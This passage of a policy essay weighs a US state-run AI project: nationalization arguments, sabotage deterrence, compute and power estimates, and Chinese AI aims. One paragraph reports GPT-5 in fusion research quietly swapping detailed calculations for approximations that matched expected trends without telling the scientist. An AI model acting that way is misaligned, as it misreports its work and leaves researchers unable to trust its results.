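Aschenbrenner gave several reasons why such a project would be better than leaving superintelligence to companies:

- **Security.** A private company probably can't protect its models from a determined foreign intelligence service. The government can vet staff, monitor them and guard data centers.
- **Control.** Elected governments command the armed forces, and he thought a chief executive should not have sole control of a technology with comparable power.
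- **Safety.** Competing companies may be afraid to slow down. A single project with a clear lead could use some of it to solve safety problems.
- **Scale.** Congress could provide trillions of dollars for chips and power.

The security argument has had the most influence. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that all American frontier laboratories are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that Chinese spies have access to them. Intelligence officials reportedly fear that China might steal AI companies' cryptography research, which suggests that the concern reaches well beyond a few essayists. But better security doesn't require a state-run project. The government already imposes strict security rules on private companies that build fighter jets and nuclear submarines, and it could do the same for AI developers.

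Aschenbrenner's forecast looked partly right by December 2026. The government had gained influence over the companies, but they had not merged and still paid for their own training.

A newer group of writers wants public ownership for different reasons. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that the government should take over the two companies if they fail financially. The companies' research teams would become something like national laboratories, and their data centers would operate like public utilities. Schneier and Sanders want these laboratories to make AI useful to the public and stop pursuing AGI.

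In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that a few rich owners should not control. A state-run project could therefore result not only from rivalry with China but also from a financial crash or a popular backlash against the companies.

### The case against

The best-known warning about provoking China comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang led the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that China would have reason to feel threatened if the United States gathered its best researchers and chips in a desert compound to build superintelligence. The project could succeed and give the United States overwhelming power, or fail and release an AI that nobody controls.

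They expect a threatened government to sabotage the project, starting with the least visible methods:

1. Spies find out how the project works.
2. Insiders or hackers quietly damage the training data, the software or the model.
3. If that fails, the rival openly attacks cooling or power systems with cyberweapons.
4. As a last resort, it bombs the data center or threatens other targets.

"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a standoff in which each government holds back because it expects the other to disable any bid for AI dominance. The paper calls this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Burying a data center would offer some protection, but the paper estimates that construction would take three to five times as long, and insiders or hackers could still disable it.

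In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with an important premise of the deterrence theory, that imminent superintelligence would threaten the power of everyone who isn't building it. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the theory against its critics and argue that governments need to do more to keep deterrence stable.

The nuclear comparison is weakest on detection. A missile launch is easy to detect, while a dangerous training run can look like an ordinary one from outside. A government might attack because of a false alarm, or notice the danger only after the other side has finished. Sabotage might only delay a project, since its owner can restore a saved copy of the model and resume training.

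If China feared American superintelligence enough to sabotage a government compound, it could have the same reason to sabotage a company's data center. A national project would mainly make the threat to China more obvious, by concentrating the work and announcing its purpose. That could still matter a great deal, because Chinese leaders can more easily tolerate several companies selling chatbots than a military program with the declared aim of building superintelligence first.

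Hendrycks also told Lawfare, which publishes a podcast on national security law, that nobody could assume a race would give the United States a substantial lead. Without one, the project would risk falling behind during the safety delays that Aschenbrenner wanted.

Both sides of the debate worry about concentration of power. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, notes that an American president can order a nuclear strike alone, and compares this with AI executives' power to release dangerous models. A state-run project would take that decision away from the executives but might give it to one president. To reduce this concentration, Congress or another independent body would need real power to stop the project.

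A single project would also reduce competition. The Pentagon was able to drop Anthropic in 2026 because OpenAI, Google and others were ready to replace it. If all these companies had merged into one project, the Pentagon would have had no alternative, and an error by the project's leaders could have held back the whole country. The AI Now Institute, which usually criticizes the industry from the left, warns that promoting national monopolies doesn't necessarily make a country more competitive. Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) opposes state control on free-market grounds and argues that every major technological revolution has produced similar calls for political control.

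Critics also doubt that the government could run AI projects well. The economist Tyler Cowen argues that it lacks the organizational capacity to nationalize AI without losing the race, according to TBPN Digest's *How to Lose the AI Arms Race* (2026). In *The National Security Case for Public AI*, Lockwood responds to a proposal for publicly run AI by asking why government involvement would speed up the industry. Problems at Genesis support some of these doubts. Its leaders spent months on a shared login, and its second year began without a settled budget.

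The objection is weaker against the commission's plan, because companies would keep doing the technical work. The government would have to write good contracts and pay on time, which is still difficult, but it wouldn't have to learn how to train a frontier model. Aschenbrenner himself expected officials to be late and clumsy, as they were at the start of the Manhattan Project.

### How large could an American project be?

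In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (July 2025) estimated how large an AI training run the United States could carry out if it spent the same share of its economy on it as it did on Apollo. At the program's peak, NASA received about 0.8 percent of US economic output. The same share of the 2025 economy would be $244 billion a year.

They assumed that 80 percent of the money would go to hardware and that each dollar would buy 30 percent more computing power every year. After three years of buying, the project would use all its chips for one 100-day training run. The chips would reach 40 percent of their rated speed, and would run twice as fast as at 16 bits by calculating with 8-bit numbers. At 2025 prices, a dollar bought 22 billion calculations per second at 16 bits. The total is:

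0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × 244 billion × 22 billion × 8.64 million seconds × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ calculations

Berg and Ho tried another method, in which the project takes over most of the Nvidia chips in the country. That gave 27 million H100-equivalents and about 3 × 10²⁹ calculations. Their final estimate was roughly 2 × 10²⁹ calculations by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-4.

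No such project began in 2025, so the dates and prices in the first method need updating. American output has grown to roughly $32.5 trillion. Epoch AI's figures for Colossus 2 imply a total cost of about $32,500 per H100-equivalent, well below what Berg and Ho expected for 2026. With their other assumptions unchanged, the estimate becomes:

| | July 2025 estimate | Updated estimate |
|---|---|---|
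| Annual budget | $244 billion | $260 billion |
| Years of buying | 2025–2027 | 2027–2029 |
| Cost per H100-equivalent in the first year | $56,000 | $32,500 |
| H100-equivalents after three years | 17 million | 32 million |
| Calculations in a 100-day run | 1.2 × 10²⁹ | 2.2 × 10²⁹ |

The updated project could do almost twice as much computing, but two years later. Its final run would be about 29 times as large as a 100-day run on all of today's Colossus 2.

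The government's money would also make less difference than it seemed to in 2025. The largest American cloud companies already invest almost three times an Apollo-sized budget each year. A national project's main advantage now would be that it could combine many companies' chips in one training run. Berg and Ho estimated that this alone would multiply the largest project's computing power by four or five. But companies would lose chips they use to serve customers and test new ideas, so the country's overall progress might not speed up nearly as much.

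Power would be a bigger obstacle than Berg and Ho suggested. They estimated that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts. They appear to have reduced the power in proportion to the chips' 40 percent utilization, but a chip that reaches 40 percent of its peak speed in training still draws most of its full power. An estimate based on Colossus 2's actual consumption and their assumption that efficiency improves 40 percent a year puts the updated project's needs at about 19 gigawatts, roughly 18 times the capacity of the largest AI data center today. The project would probably have to spread its chips over several sites, which makes a single training run harder.

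Berg and Ho also acknowledged that developers need time for smaller test runs before such a large one, and that a sudden government order would push up chip prices. They added that a war over Taiwan might give Washington a reason to start the project while cutting off its main source of chips.

China would run short of domestic chips before it ran short of money. At the Horinger site's costs, the same 0.8 percent of its economy, about 1.1 trillion yuan ($165 billion) a year, would pay for more than twice Huawei's estimated chip production for 2026.

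### What do Chinese leaders want from AI?

American supporters of a national project often assume that China is racing toward AGI too. Other observers think Chinese leaders mainly want to use AI in factories, hospitals, laboratories and government offices. If they are right, an American crash program to reach AGI first could prompt China to start racing.

Official policy mostly supports the second view. The AI+ initiative aims for more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 to emphasize applications. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) reports that he again promoted open-source AI as a public good at the Shanghai conference in July 2026. The commission's August 2026 study also describes China collecting data from businesses and machines, which is more useful for industrial AI and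 robots than for a secret superintelligence program.

There is also some evidence of larger ambitions. In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) or "general-purpose AI". Depending on the translation, the same sentence can read as a plan for superintelligence or as support for chatbots. Chinese company leaders have been clearer. In 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, set out a path to "artificial superintelligence". DeepSeek's Liang has named AGI as his goal, and state investors knew this when they put billions into the company in 2026.

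A government can pursue both industrial policy and superintelligence, because a general-purpose model that can do most office work would help with both. China's chip shortage makes the evidence harder to interpret, because a government that wanted superintelligence but lacked chips would also support chipmakers, encourage efficient models and promote applications in the meantime.

A clearer sign would be a decision to sacrifice wide use of AI for a lead at the frontier. Beijing could, for instance, move most of the best chips to one developer or stop companies from publishing their strongest models. Asia Society notes reports that the government was considering export restrictions on advanced models, although Chinese laboratory leaders said they had felt no pressure to stop publishing theirs.

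On the public evidence, Chinese leaders probably prioritize wide industrial use while keeping the option of developing more powerful systems. The House committee argues that China gives away models partly to make other countries depend on them, which would be another reason to keep them cheap, good and widely available.

### Do state programs make AI safer?

State programs have so far done more to speed up research than to test AI for safety. The Genesis order has security rules, but it doesn't require anyone to test whether a model can deceive its operators or help make a biological weapon. DOE plans safety benchmarks, though its published goals are mainly about faster research.

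Public laboratories could still offer expertise and independent testing that companies can't. NNSA's scientists know which details about nuclear weapons are dangerous, and much of that knowledge is secret. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it and NNSA had developed a classifier that separated worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones with 96 percent accuracy in preliminary tests. In China, Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk tests give outsiders some evidence that doesn't come from the models' developers.

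Scientific agents also bring more ordinary risks. Goodrich recounts that Brian Spears, now technical director of Genesis, tried using GPT-5 in fusion research and found it covered problems with "numerical duct tape". It replaced detailed calculations with approximations that followed the trend he expected, without telling him. In a closed loop, such an error could influence the next experiment before anyone noticed. The problem may be smaller with today's models, but a program meant to turn years of work into weeks needs checks that are almost as fast.

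Goodrich also cites a January 2026 study by researchers in Chicago and Beijing, who found that scientists who relied heavily on AI tended to choose subjects with plenty of existing data, and that their papers led to less follow-on research. If both governments reward the same fast, data-rich projects, they could neglect the unfamiliar subjects where new risks and discoveries are harder to foresee.

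Rivalry could lead governments to accept more risk. Hendrycks and colleagues write that before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. They fear that leaders in an AI race might accept a 10 percent or greater risk of losing control, over 30,000 times Compton's limit. A state-run project could move more cautiously than a company that needs revenue, but only if its leaders believed they had time.

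The countries' political systems affect who can slow a program down. Congress can refuse a president's request for money, and American companies can challenge the government in court, as Anthropic did. Chinese developers have no comparable way to fight a decision by the party leadership, and China's legislature doesn't openly reject the government's budget requests. But the two systems differ less in how they run the programs day to day. Both governments rely on companies for the best models, and both keep some of their rules secret. Chinese officials also have to persuade local governments and state companies with their own interests.
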